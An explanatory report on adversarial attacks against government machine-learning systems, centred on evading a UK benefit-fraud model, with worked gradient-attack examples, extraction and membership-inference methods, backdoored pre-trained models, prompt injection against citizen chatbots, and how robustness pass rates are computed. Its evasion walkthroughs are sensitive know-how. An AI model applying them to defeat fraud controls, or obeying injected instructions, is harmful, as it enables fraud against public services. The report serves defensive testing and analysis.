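# Adversarial attacks and defences in government AI systems: what tests on synthetic and benchmark data show

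## What are adversarial attacks, and why are government systems a target?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to cause a machine-learning model to make mistakes, leak information or serve the attacker's purpose. Public bodies now use such models to flag suspicious benefit claims and tax returns, compare faces, analyse imagery and answer citizens' questions. Each of these uses is a target because somebody gains if the model gets it wrong.

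People in Britain who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover the weeks before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a model that estimates the probability of fraud, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description of the tool from December 2025. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. An applicant who is lying about his circumstances might suspect that some of his answers draw attention, and change them (a different rent, a different household) until his request resembles ordinary ones. The claim would still be false, but the model would no longer flag it, and DWP would pay the advance unless another fraud control stopped the request.

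The rent and household details are invented because DWP keeps the model's inputs secret, but the weakness is real. In its fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department accepts that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, and that a fraudulent request may therefore share the characteristics of legitimate ones.

In the nearest documented case, which is cruder, a gang in London made thousands of false Universal Credit claims between October 2016 and May 2021, using forged payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters, and took more than £50 million. When the department rejected a claim, the gang tried again until it went through, according to *Members of Britain's biggest benefit fraud gang convicted*, by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). The gang was not attacking the Advances model, which the National Audit Office (NAO) dates to May 2022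 in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. But an attacker would also probe a model by resubmitting until something works.

### Model, score and threshold

A model here is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs fit a set of past examples. The Advances model's examples are old requests with known outcomes. Inference means using the trained model on a new case. A classifier like DWP's produces a score at inference, and the agency needs a decision threshold to turn that score into an action.

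The model gives a request with details *x* a score *f*(*x*), and the agency refers the request to a person if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. In an invented example with *t* = 0.60, a request that scores 0.71 gets a human check. The lying applicant wants an altered request *x′* that he can submit, that would still get him the payment, and for which *f*(*x′*) < 0.60. This is an evasion attack, which changes the input to a finished model to make its output wrong but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

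In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The two kinds of attack can overlap in a fraud system. DWP retrains its model on past outcomes, so an undetected fraudulent request could enter the next round of training as an example of an honest one, whether or not the fraudster intended this.

An agency that suspects evasion can lower its threshold or widen its criteria, but it will then stop more honest people too. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes one such change in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026). The IRS had noticed a new pattern of identity theft and widened its filters to catch it. The number of affected returns selected rose from 78,000 to 263,000 in a year, and the share of those that were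 legitimate rose from 22 to 50 percent. TIGTA does not specify how many of the filters, if any, use machine learning, but a machine-learning score would involve the same trade-off.

### How NIST sorts the attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current classification of adversarial attacks in March 2025, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

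Adversarial attacks differ depending on whether the AI system is predictive or generative. Predictive systems output a label or a number, such as a fraud score, while generative systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images or other content.

An attacker targeting either type may have one of three goals. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely use of the system. For example, poisoned training data might make a fraud model flag so many honest claims that staff cannot work through them. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and the altered advance request is an example. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" more broadly than usual, to cover theft of the model itself as well as exposure of the people in its training data. One privacy attack, membership inference, only establishes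 whether a given record was in the training set. If the training set is a list of people whom an agency once investigated, that is enough to reveal that a person was investigated.

Attackers of generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means bypassing the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. This goal does not apply to predictive systems, because their outputs, such as fraud scores, contain nothing the owner would need to forbid.

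Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The attacker might know the type of model and the form of its inputs, for example, but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Testers still use white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case.

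An attacker's access, which NIST treats under capabilities, is separate from their knowledge. A former contractor might know a fraud model thoroughly but have no way to alter it, and a claimant can submit whatever they like without knowing anything about the model. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to send queries. With generative systems, an attacker may also control resources, meaning documents or web pages that the system will read while it works.

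Together, these entries make up most of a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Resources are not one of NIST's five dimensions, but they matter a good deal for government services. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. A single claimant could not realistically submit 1,000 applications, but doing so is more feasible for a gang that already files thousands of false claims.

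### Four uses and their attackers

Scoring claims and tax returns is the use closest to the opening case. The attackers are claimants, taxpayers, dishonest tax preparers and organised gangs, who can change what they declare and the documents behind it. How well this works depends on what the agency can check independently, because an attacker can freely set any figure that cannot yet be checked. In the 2024 US filing season, about 20 million returns reported income on a form for pensions and annuities. TIGTA found that for 15 million of them, the IRS did not yet hold the payer's own copy when the return arrived, because payers had until 31 March to send it.

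Attackers also need some signal that a change has worked. A DWP applicant whose request fails may submit another, which gives him one. It is a poor signal, however. A human makes every decision to decline, and DWP mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen ones, without telling the employee which is which. The applicant cannot tell whether his score, another fraud control or bad luck brought him to that employee's desk. The model's direct yield is also modest: in about three years staff rejected some 7,000 requests that it had marked as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

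Systems that check faces and camera images attract different attackers, including impostors who want to be accepted as someone else, wanted persons who want to be missed, and intruders. They can change what the camera sees. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes (synthetic video or images of a face) or pictures of other people in order to collect pandemic unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors alleged that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences through the same service, in a scheme worth $2.5 million. Vassilev and colleagues count both as real-world evasion. Masks and wigs require no mathematics, so a test that considers only computed changes to pixels leaves them out. Police use facial recognition too, and the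 FBI listed it among nine "high-impact" AI uses for 2025, as FEDagent reports in *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

Agencies also buy or download models pre-trained by outside organisations, which the agencies or their contractors then adapt. The attacker in this case might be the model's publisher, an insider at a supplier, or a stranger who tampers with data that the supplier collects from the web. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy lapsed domains on such a list and replace their content. By changing training data, parameters or code, an attacker can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an image classifier bought for sorting aerial photographs might work perfectly until a certain marking appears in the frame. Adapting the model to the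 agency's own task does not reliably remove a backdoor, since researchers have shown that some survive this further training.

Two groups of people might attack a chatbot that answers citizens. The first is the citizens who use it, who can type anything and may want forbidden output, the chatbot's hidden instructions or somebody else's data. The second is third parties who never use the service but can plant text in web pages or uploaded documents, if the chatbot consults them. Both groups can attempt prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in text that it should treat as data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, so the model cannot reliably distinguish the agency's instructions from other people's text. A fraud model that receives a number in a field for rent does not have this flaw.

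### What sets public bodies apart

Banks and shops face many of the same attackers as governments. In *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Sehatbakhsh, Daw and three colleagues at the consultancy Accenture made an early attempt to describe how government differs. They started from the premise that a public service has to deal with users it may not be able to trust, and that duties of transparency make protection harder.

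Three examples illustrate how government systems could be attacked. In the first, a broker who resells government-backed loans repeatedly queries the agency's risk model, works out its thresholds, and uses them to undercut others. In the second, an intruder carries a printed picture that stops a camera system from detecting him as a person. In the third, an estate agent in a small town combines the outputs of a census agency's housing growth model with other records to single out particular houses. A black-box attacker, who like the broker can only query a model, may be able to reconstruct it and then attack the copy with full knowledge of how it works.

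Sehatbakhsh and colleagues considered only users attacking a finished model, but tampering with training is hard to ignore now that agencies build on other people's models. Their remark that there "aren't many current instances" of machine learning in government services is also out of date, at least in the United States. The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, up 105 percent on the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69 percent because it starts from a higher total for 2024, and attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting rules. It counts 445 "high-impact" uses, meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. Nearly 60 percent of the high-impact uses with a known status were still in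 a pilot or an earlier stage. Britain's benefits department, DWP, was further behind, with only one machine-learning model, the Advances model, in live service at scale in July 2025.

The duty to serve everyone makes government systems harder to secure, because an agency can't stop dealing with someone who behaves oddly, as a private lender can by closing the account. A benefits office has to take a new application even from someone it turned down last week.

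People who lose a payment can usually ask why, and every true and specific answer also tells dishonest applicants which details counted. With a learned model, the agency may struggle to answer at all, because the reasoning behind a denied benefit can be hard to explain or reproduce, as Brookings points out. DWP handles this by having a human decide, letting people appeal against that decision, and keeping quiet about the model. In ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom-of-information law, accepted this secrecy for the fraud models. The IRS keeps its criteria for selecting returns secret on the same grounds, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.

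The best public examination of how much this secrecy protects is the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). Hurfurt had asked for DWP's data-protection assessments of its fraud analytics, and DWP argued that these would show criminals how its systems work. The tribunal dismissed his appeal. It accepted that small disclosures can add up to a fuller picture, but declined to give DWP's own opinion significant weight. DWP had offered two gang prosecutions as evidence, one of them the £50 million case, and the tribunal noted no suggestion in either that the fraudsters knew anything about how the department processed data. The gangs apparently obtained large sums without that knowledge, so the case for secrecy rests on what better-informed attackers might do.

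Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of fully deployed US federal AI uses, counting only the minority of entries that give any detail on development. An agency that uses contractors may be unable to inspect its own system's training data or parameters, while people outside the agency can. It is therefore risky for a test to assume that an attacker will see only the system's outputs.

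### Why the tests use other data

An outside researcher measuring how well a benefit-fraud model withstands attack would want the model and a large set of real claims with known outcomes. DWP releases neither, and it also withholds the model's architecture and the description, quantity and sources of the data behind it. Claims contain incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, and a file of confirmed frauds would reveal what the department catches. Tax returns, police photographs and intelligence imagery are hard to release for similar reasons, to varying degrees.

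Researchers therefore use benchmark and synthetic data as substitutes. Benchmark data are a fixed, shared test set that lets different teams compare models or defences on equal terms. Synthetic data are records, images or text that a program or model has generated to replace material from the system's real use. The categories overlap, since a team can generate synthetic claims and then publish them as a benchmark. Operational data are the records that a service handles. They come from an operational system, which is the whole service in use, including its model, sensors, software, staff and procedures. In the DWP case, the system includes the employee who reads the referral and the rule that lets a declined applicant try again, neither of which appears in a file of test records.

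Agencies can use operational data in ways that outsiders cannot. DWP, for instance, refers a random sample of requests to a human regardless of the model's output, which can catch fraud that the model missed. From these referrals, the department calculates that its model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. That figure describes the people who applied in 2024–25, and doesn't measure how the model would perform against applicants deliberately trying to evade it. Estimating that requires building an attack and running it.

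## How does an attacker change a model's decision from outside?

An attacker who can't touch a model's parameters or its training data can still choose what to submit. Researchers treat that choice as an optimisation problem. Take a record *x*, such as a claim, whose correct label is *y*. A loss function *L* measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, so it is small when the model is right and large when it is wrong. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and an evasion attack adjusts the record to raise it:

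maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *δ* is the change to the record and *ε* is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because a fraudster could replace his whole claim with an honest person's. Testers measure the size of a change, ‖*δ*‖, in more than one way. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one.

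### Following the gradient

Suppose an agency scores claims with this invented formula, and flags a claim when *z* is above 0:

*z* = 0.9*a* − 0.6*b* + 1.2*c* − 0.5

Here *a* is the amount claimed, *b* is the time since the claimant registered, and *c* is the number of claims that use the same bank account. All three are standardised, so a value of 1.0 means one standard deviation above the average claim. A fraudulent claim at (1.0, −0.5, 0.8) is fairly large, comes from a claimant who registered more recently than average, and uses an account that appears on more claims than usual. It scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.96 − 0.5 = 1.66, and the agency flags it.

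The fast gradient sign method, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, changes the record in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list of slopes, one per feature, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that feature grew a little. He keeps only the sign of each slope, then moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

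*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

For a fraudulent claim, the loss rises as *z* falls, so the attacker lowers *a*, raises *b* and lowers *c*. With a budget of 0.7, the claim becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and evades the flag, because *z* = 0.27 − 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.23. Each unit of budget lowers *z* by 0.9 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.7, so any budget above 1.66 / 2.7, or about 0.61, would have been enough.

Few models are this simple. In a neural network the slopes differ from place to place, so the best direction can change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step would exceed the budget, the attacker moves the record back to the nearest allowed point, which is called projection. With steps of 0.2, the fraud score falls from 1.66 to 1.12, then 0.58, then 0.04. A fourth full step would bring the change in each feature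 to 0.8, so the projection cuts it to 0.7 and the score ends at −0.23. The single step did equally well here because a linear score has the same slopes everywhere. On a neural network, PGD usually finds a higher loss than a single step, but it takes more computation.

Both methods need white-box access and a usable gradient. Gradient-boosted decision trees add up the results of many short chains of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above £600. Their score stays flat until a feature crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial fraud and credit models, describes such trees as a common choice for fraud detection in production and doesn't count gradient attacks on them as valid tests.

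### Working from answers alone

An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can estimate the slopes by sending inputs. If the service returns a score, he can submit the claim again with *a* raised by 0.1, see *z* rise by 0.09, and conclude that the slope is 0.9. Vassilev and colleagues call this a score-based attack. It works on any model that returns a score, though a model with hundreds of features requires many measurements.

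Many public services return only a decision. The attacker then needs one claim that the agency flags and one that it passes. He tests a claim halfway between them, which shows which half contains the point where the decision changes, and repeats the test on that half. Eight queries narrow the location of that point to 1/256 of the original distance. From there, the Boundary Attack takes random steps along the decision boundary and discards those that land on the wrong side. HopSkipJump, which builds on it, estimates the direction of the boundary to use fewer queries.

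An attacker can't easily make many queries when each one is a claim in somebody's name. He can develop most of the attack on a substitute model, trained either on answers collected from the target or on similar data of his own. He runs PGD on the substitute as often as he likes and submits only the finished record. The attack often transfers to the target because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, how often it transfers depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Researchers have used a substitute model of this kind to evade Proofpoint's email protection.

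Criminals may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, apparently without using optimisation.

### Why a record is harder to change than a picture

An attacker can set a pixel to almost any value, but he can't freely change every field of a claim. In the fraud score, the agency calculates *c* by comparing account numbers across claims, so the claimant doesn't enter it himself. If he cannot change it, a budget of 0.7 lowers *z* by only 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.6) = 1.05. The score falls only to 0.61, and the claim stays flagged. He would need a budget above 1.11, nearly twice as much as before.

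Fields that the fraudster can influence have limits too. Suppose the average account appears on 1.4 claims, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The fraudster's account started with two claims, which gives *c* = 0.8. The successful attack set *c* to 0.1, which would require 1.475 claims, but the number of claims must be whole. He can't reduce the time since registration, and he can increase it only by waiting. Some fields also depend on others. If the form asks for a weekly rent, a number of weeks and a total, he can't lower the total without lowering at least one of the other two.

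A numerical budget can also exclude attacks that are easy to carry out. If the fraudster gives a bank account that no other claim uses, which may take him an afternoon to arrange, the count falls from two to one and *c* falls from 0.8 to −0.53. That alone brings *z* down to 0.06, and if he also reduces *a* by 0.1, *z* falls to −0.03. A test with a budget of 0.7 would not include this attack, because *c* changes by 1.33.

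Researchers add such limits to the optimisation problem by requiring the altered record *x* + *δ* to belong to a set Ω of records that satisfy them. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a loan application, where a salary can't be negative. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes between rules on which fields the attacker can change, rules on the types and ranges that a field allows, and rules that link fields. It found 13 studies that deal with all three. Not every study does. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker alter every feature of a network-traffic record, and lists this among its limitations.

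### What the benchmarks found

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) made the first broad comparison of how well neural networks for tabular data withstand attacks that obey the data's rules. Later work still builds on it. It sets out the rules for five public data sets and evaluates more than 200 models of five designs. Its attack combines a version of PGD that respects these rules with a genetic search, which breeds altered records over 100 generations, favouring those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break no rules. The standard limit on changes to a record is an L2 distance of 0.5.

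The attacks targeted only records that the model had classified correctly and that belonged to the class that mattered most, such as rejected loans or phishing addresses. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five designs after ordinary training. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still gets right under attack, measured here only within the attacked class.

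| Data set | Features | Rules | Accuracy before attack (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 |
| Lending Club loans | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.0–53.6 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0 | 93.0–97.0 |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4 | 8.9–58.0 |
| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8 | 5.3–60.9 |

(For the loans, the appendix gives 47 features and ten rules.)

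Accuracy before an attack was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. On the loan data, TabTransformer was the most accurate of the five designs before the attack, at 69.5 percent, but fell to 7.9 percent under it. STG, the least accurate at 66.4 percent, fell to 53.6 percent. Adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data, raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack to 70.3 percent.

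The high scores in the malware row are hard to interpret because of how Simonetto and colleagues count failed attacks. If the attack produces a record that breaks a rule, they treat the attempt as a failure and restore the original, which the model classifies correctly. This is fair to the model, since a real system could reject an impossible record, but it also means that a model scores well when the attack keeps breaking the rules. Each rule involves most of the 24,222 malware features, and the researchers call the data set challenging to attack, so the models may be robust or the attack may have failed to produce valid records.

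Two years later Zeng and colleagues measured how much this matters. They attacked the same neural network with the same budget (L∞ of 0.1, ten steps) and varied only the handling of the rules. On Lending Club loans, they first ran an ordinary attack and threw out the invalid records afterwards. An average of 3.7 records remained that both obeyed the rules and changed the model's prediction, from a test set of roughly 27,000. Next, they repaired the record after every step of the attack. The main repair was to recompute the monthly instalment from the other loan terms:

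instalment = amount × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

where *r* is the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. The count rose to 2,071. When they also locked the fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, it rose again, to 2,832.3.

Locking fields helped the attacker by keeping the attack away from fields where a change would break other rules, and every altered record came out valid. The lock did not make the model easier to fool, since the reported success rates imply about 2,830 changed predictions with or without it.

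Locking had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments. Repair during the attack produced 93.7 valid evasions on average, and locking reduced this to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on fields that a payer cannot change. The invented fraud score behaves the same way when *c* is fixed. An agency that wants a model to withstand evasion could check how much of the score depends on what the applicant declares.

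Zeng and colleagues count every changed prediction, so some of the 2,832 may be loans that the attack switched from a prediction of sound to bad, which no borrower would want. They describe the budget as a stress test and acknowledge that it doesn't measure an attacker's costs.

An attack that ignores the rules on which records are possible can make a model look weaker than it is if the tester counts impossible records as successes, or stronger if the tester discards them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran into both problems with AURORA, a tool that scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100. They tested it on a tree-based classifier that separates benign network traffic from several kinds of attack. The classifier used four features (two numbers, the protocol and the connection state) and classified 99.3 percent of 1,000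 sampled records correctly.

HopSkipJump in its original form changed 81.8 percent of the model's predictions, but many of the altered records were invalid, with values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only hold 0 or 1. After the researchers added rounding and allowed only one category per field, HopSkipJump changed 42.9 percent of the predictions, and the Boundary Attack's rate fell from 68.8 to 9.4 percent. A2PM, which draws on the distribution of the data, was the most effective method within these limits. It changed 89.2 percent of the predictions in under a fifth of a second and made the model classify 84.5 percent of the malicious records as benign.

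AURORA's score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: targeted successes, changed predictions and the relative loss of accuracy. The tool discounts the first two when the altered records are implausible. In the worst case, the score is 100 − (84.5 + 89.2 + 88.6) / 3, or about 13, which Silva and colleagues label "not robust". The same classifier averages 65, or "robust", across all the methods with constraints, partly because one method produced no adversarial records. With the unconstrained methods, it scores 83 on average and 73 in the worst case, because the discount removes nearly all of their successes. The researchers present this as a warning that a wrongly tested model can appear robust. Of the four scores, 13 is the relevant one when the attacker can choose any method.

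Even that figure depends on a lenient definition of what is plausible. The tool accepts a distance of about 4 between the old and new records, and swapping one category for another counts as 2. A record can therefore change both its protocol and its connection state and still pass, although an intruder can't freely choose either. The rules for the other methods apply only after the attack has finished, and Silva and colleagues leave links between fields to future work. The study also covers only one classifier with four features, so it is better evidence about how to test than about how robust models for tabular data are in general.

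### Copying a model, and asking who was in its training data

Transfer attacks work best when the attacker has a good copy of the target model. Building a copy from the target's answers is called model extraction. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe it as solving a system of equations for the model's weights, using known inputs and outputs. The fraud score has four unknowns, three weights and a constant, so four suitably different claims and their scores are enough to recover it exactly. Extracting a larger model takes more queries and usually produces an approximate copy. Researchers judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of new records on which it agrees with the original.

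Membership inference exploits the tendency of a model that has fitted its training examples too closely to be more confident about them than about new ones. The attacker can train his own models on records he chooses and learn how confidence differs between records inside and outside the training set. He then checks the target model's confidence on the record of the person he is interested in to infer whether it was in the training data. If he has already extracted a faithful copy of the model, he can do part of this without sending the agency any more queries.

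### Do reasons for refusal give a fraud model away?

In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Linda Miller of the Program Integrity Alliance argues that government systems are particularly easy to copy because US agencies often have to give detailed reasons when they deny benefits. She regards each denial letter as a free data point for anyone reconstructing the model, and wants agencies to review how much their notices reveal. She accepts that the explanations are legally required, and cites no case of a model copied from letters.

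The argument holds only if the letter describes how the model reached its score. With DWP's advances, the letter would give the employee's grounds, for example a tenancy agreement that didn't check out, so an attacker who trained a copy on those letters would be copying the employee, not the model. The attacker must also be able to collect enough letters, each of which needs a claim and an identity. And the reasons must add information beyond the outcome, because "paid" or "refused" is already a label to train on.

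Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested whether explanations help an attacker copy a model. They took an existing attack that uses explanations to copy tabular models and replaced its components one at a time, on six public data sets and five types of model, with a limit of 100 or 1,000 queries. One component was a ranking of the features that had most influenced a decision, which is close to a letter that lists the main factors. When they swapped the ranking for a random choice of features, the copy's fidelity to the original model hardly changed. With SHAP, a common explanation method, fidelity was on average 0.16 percentage points lower with the ranking than with random features (95 percent interval for the difference −1.77 to 1.35). With LIME, another explanation method, it was 0.64 points lower.

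LIME also returns cut-off values for numerical features, and these did help the attack, by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 on one data set. By default, these values are quartiles of the background data and contain no information about the model, so attackers could usually work out equivalent values from a few records of their own. An attacker with examples of only a few classes, however, did 5.4 points better with the service's own values. Magara and colleagues then built an attack that requests no explanations. It beat the original attack by 7 points on data with numerical features.

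This is evidence against the claim that a list of factors reveals a model, but the experiments differ from a benefits office in several ways. The attacker received a probability with every answer and knew what type of model he was copying, and a refusal letter includes neither. None of the six data sets concerns fraud; they include data on crops, mushrooms and handwritten digits.

Fidelity measures how closely a copy matches the model, but a fraudster may only want to get one claim through. If a letter names the shared bank account, he can learn to use another account without building a copy. Magara and colleagues cite work by Quan and colleagues, which found that such rankings can reduce the number of queries needed for both evasion and extraction. Miller's worry therefore seems stronger for evasion than for copying, at least where the letter names something the applicant can change.

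A counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have reversed the decision, reveals far more than a ranking does. For the flagged claim in the example, the explanation might be that it would have passed with an amount 1.84 standard deviations lower, a registration 2.77 standard deviations older, or a shared-account count 1.38 lower on the same scale. Each of these changes gives a point on the decision boundary. Three such points fix a plane, so a single letter listing all three would reveal the entire rule for flagging claims.

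Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, built faithful copies of models from counterfactuals, even with few queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) showed, in theory and in experiments, that attackers can use optimal counterfactuals to efficiently extract decision trees and models that combine many trees. To reconstruct a tree exactly, however, an attacker needs the nearest counterfactual within a region of their choosing, and Magara and colleagues note that real explanation services rarely provide that.

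An agency can explain a refusal without revealing exactly where the model's decision boundary lies. It can state which fact it disbelieved and on what evidence, and leave out scores, cut-offs and advice on how the claim would have passed. Giving no reasons would harm honest applicants most, because people stopped by a filter's mistake need to know what the agency thinks is wrong before they can correct it. A fraudster already knows what is false in his claim, and he learns that this version failed even from a refusal without reasons.

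## How is a robustness pass rate calculated?

A robustness pass rate is the share of adversarial test cases in which the system meets a stated criterion. It shows how often the system fails in testing, whereas a single successful attack shows only that it can fail. There is no standard criterion, and testers also choose the cases, the attacks and the way to combine results. Two teams can therefore report different rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

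Suppose an agency tests a fraud model on 1,000 synthetic claims, 200 of which are fraudulent (all figures for this model are invented). The model labels 920 claims correctly before an attack and 640 after it. Those counts are compatible with pass rates from 25 to almost 70 percent.

### The cases and the attacker

A pass rate describes only cases like the ones in the test. If none of the 1,000 claims comes from a self-employed person, the rate may not hold for the self-employed. If a program generated all the claims from 20 templates, they contain less information than 1,000 unrelated claims would. Testers should report how many cases they used, where the cases came from and whether they drew them at random.

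*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced public leaderboards for image classifiers on three benchmark collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

Under the threat model, the attacker has white-box access and a fixed perturbation budget. On the main leaderboards, the attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps on that scale. The budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Another CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the L2 distance to 0.5 instead.

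Croce and colleagues also exclude from their leaderboard models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify something. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The rule on gradients would exclude the boosted trees common in fraud detection, so an agency that uses them has no equivalent leaderboard.

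### The attacks

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of all test cases that the model gets right under every change within the budget. Testers usually can't compute it, because there are too many possible changes to check. Instead, they run attacks and calculate the share of cases the model still gets right. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might make the model get more cases wrong.

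A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the true value. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 is an exception. Its robust accuracy is proven to be at least 32.24 percent, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64 percent, so the true value lies between the two. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73 percent on unattacked pictures.

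Weak attacks made many early defences look better than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step attack described earlier. The tester has to choose PGD's step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. PGD can also stall when a model is very confident, because the gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

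Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same method with a different loss, described below;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method limited to 5,000 queries.

The new loss uses the scores *z* that the model gives to each class. If *y* is the correct class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

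−(*z*ᵧ − highest score of any other class) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the model look far more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack still has a direction to follow. The formula requires at least three classes, so testers would have to replace it for a model that only separates fraudulent claims from honest ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Even AutoAttack can be too weak. The developers of one model had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 percent, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50 percent. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40 percent by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. AutoAttack now displays a warning when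 Square Attack breaks noticeably more cases than the white-box attacks did, because an attacker who knows the model's internals should do better than one who doesn't.

### What counts as a pass, and out of how many?

For robust accuracy, any wrong label counts as a failure. Suppose that before the attack the fraud model catches 150 of the 200 fraudulent claims and clears 770 of the 800 honest ones, for a total of 920 correct labels. The attack then gets 100 of the caught fraudulent claims past the model and causes it to flag 180 of the cleared honest claims, leaving 640 correct labels. A fraudster cares only about the 100 fraudulent claims that got through, but the 180 false alarms matter if somebody wants to flood the agency with them.

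The same test supports five different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 640 / 1,000 | 64.0 |
| Pass rate among initially correct cases | 640 / 920 | 69.6 |
| Attack success rate among initially correct cases | 280 / 920 | 30.4 |
| Fraudulent claims still caught, out of those caught before | 50 / 150 | 33.3 |
| Fraudulent claims still caught, out of all fraudulent claims | 50 / 200 | 25.0 |

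The 69.6 percent figure isolates the effect of the attack because it leaves out the 80 claims that the model got wrong even without it. It can also make a poor model look good. A model that labels only 100 claims correctly, and still labels 90 of them correctly under attack, has a pass rate of 90 percent by this measure but a robust accuracy of 9 percent. The last row is the most useful for an agency worried about losing money to fraud.

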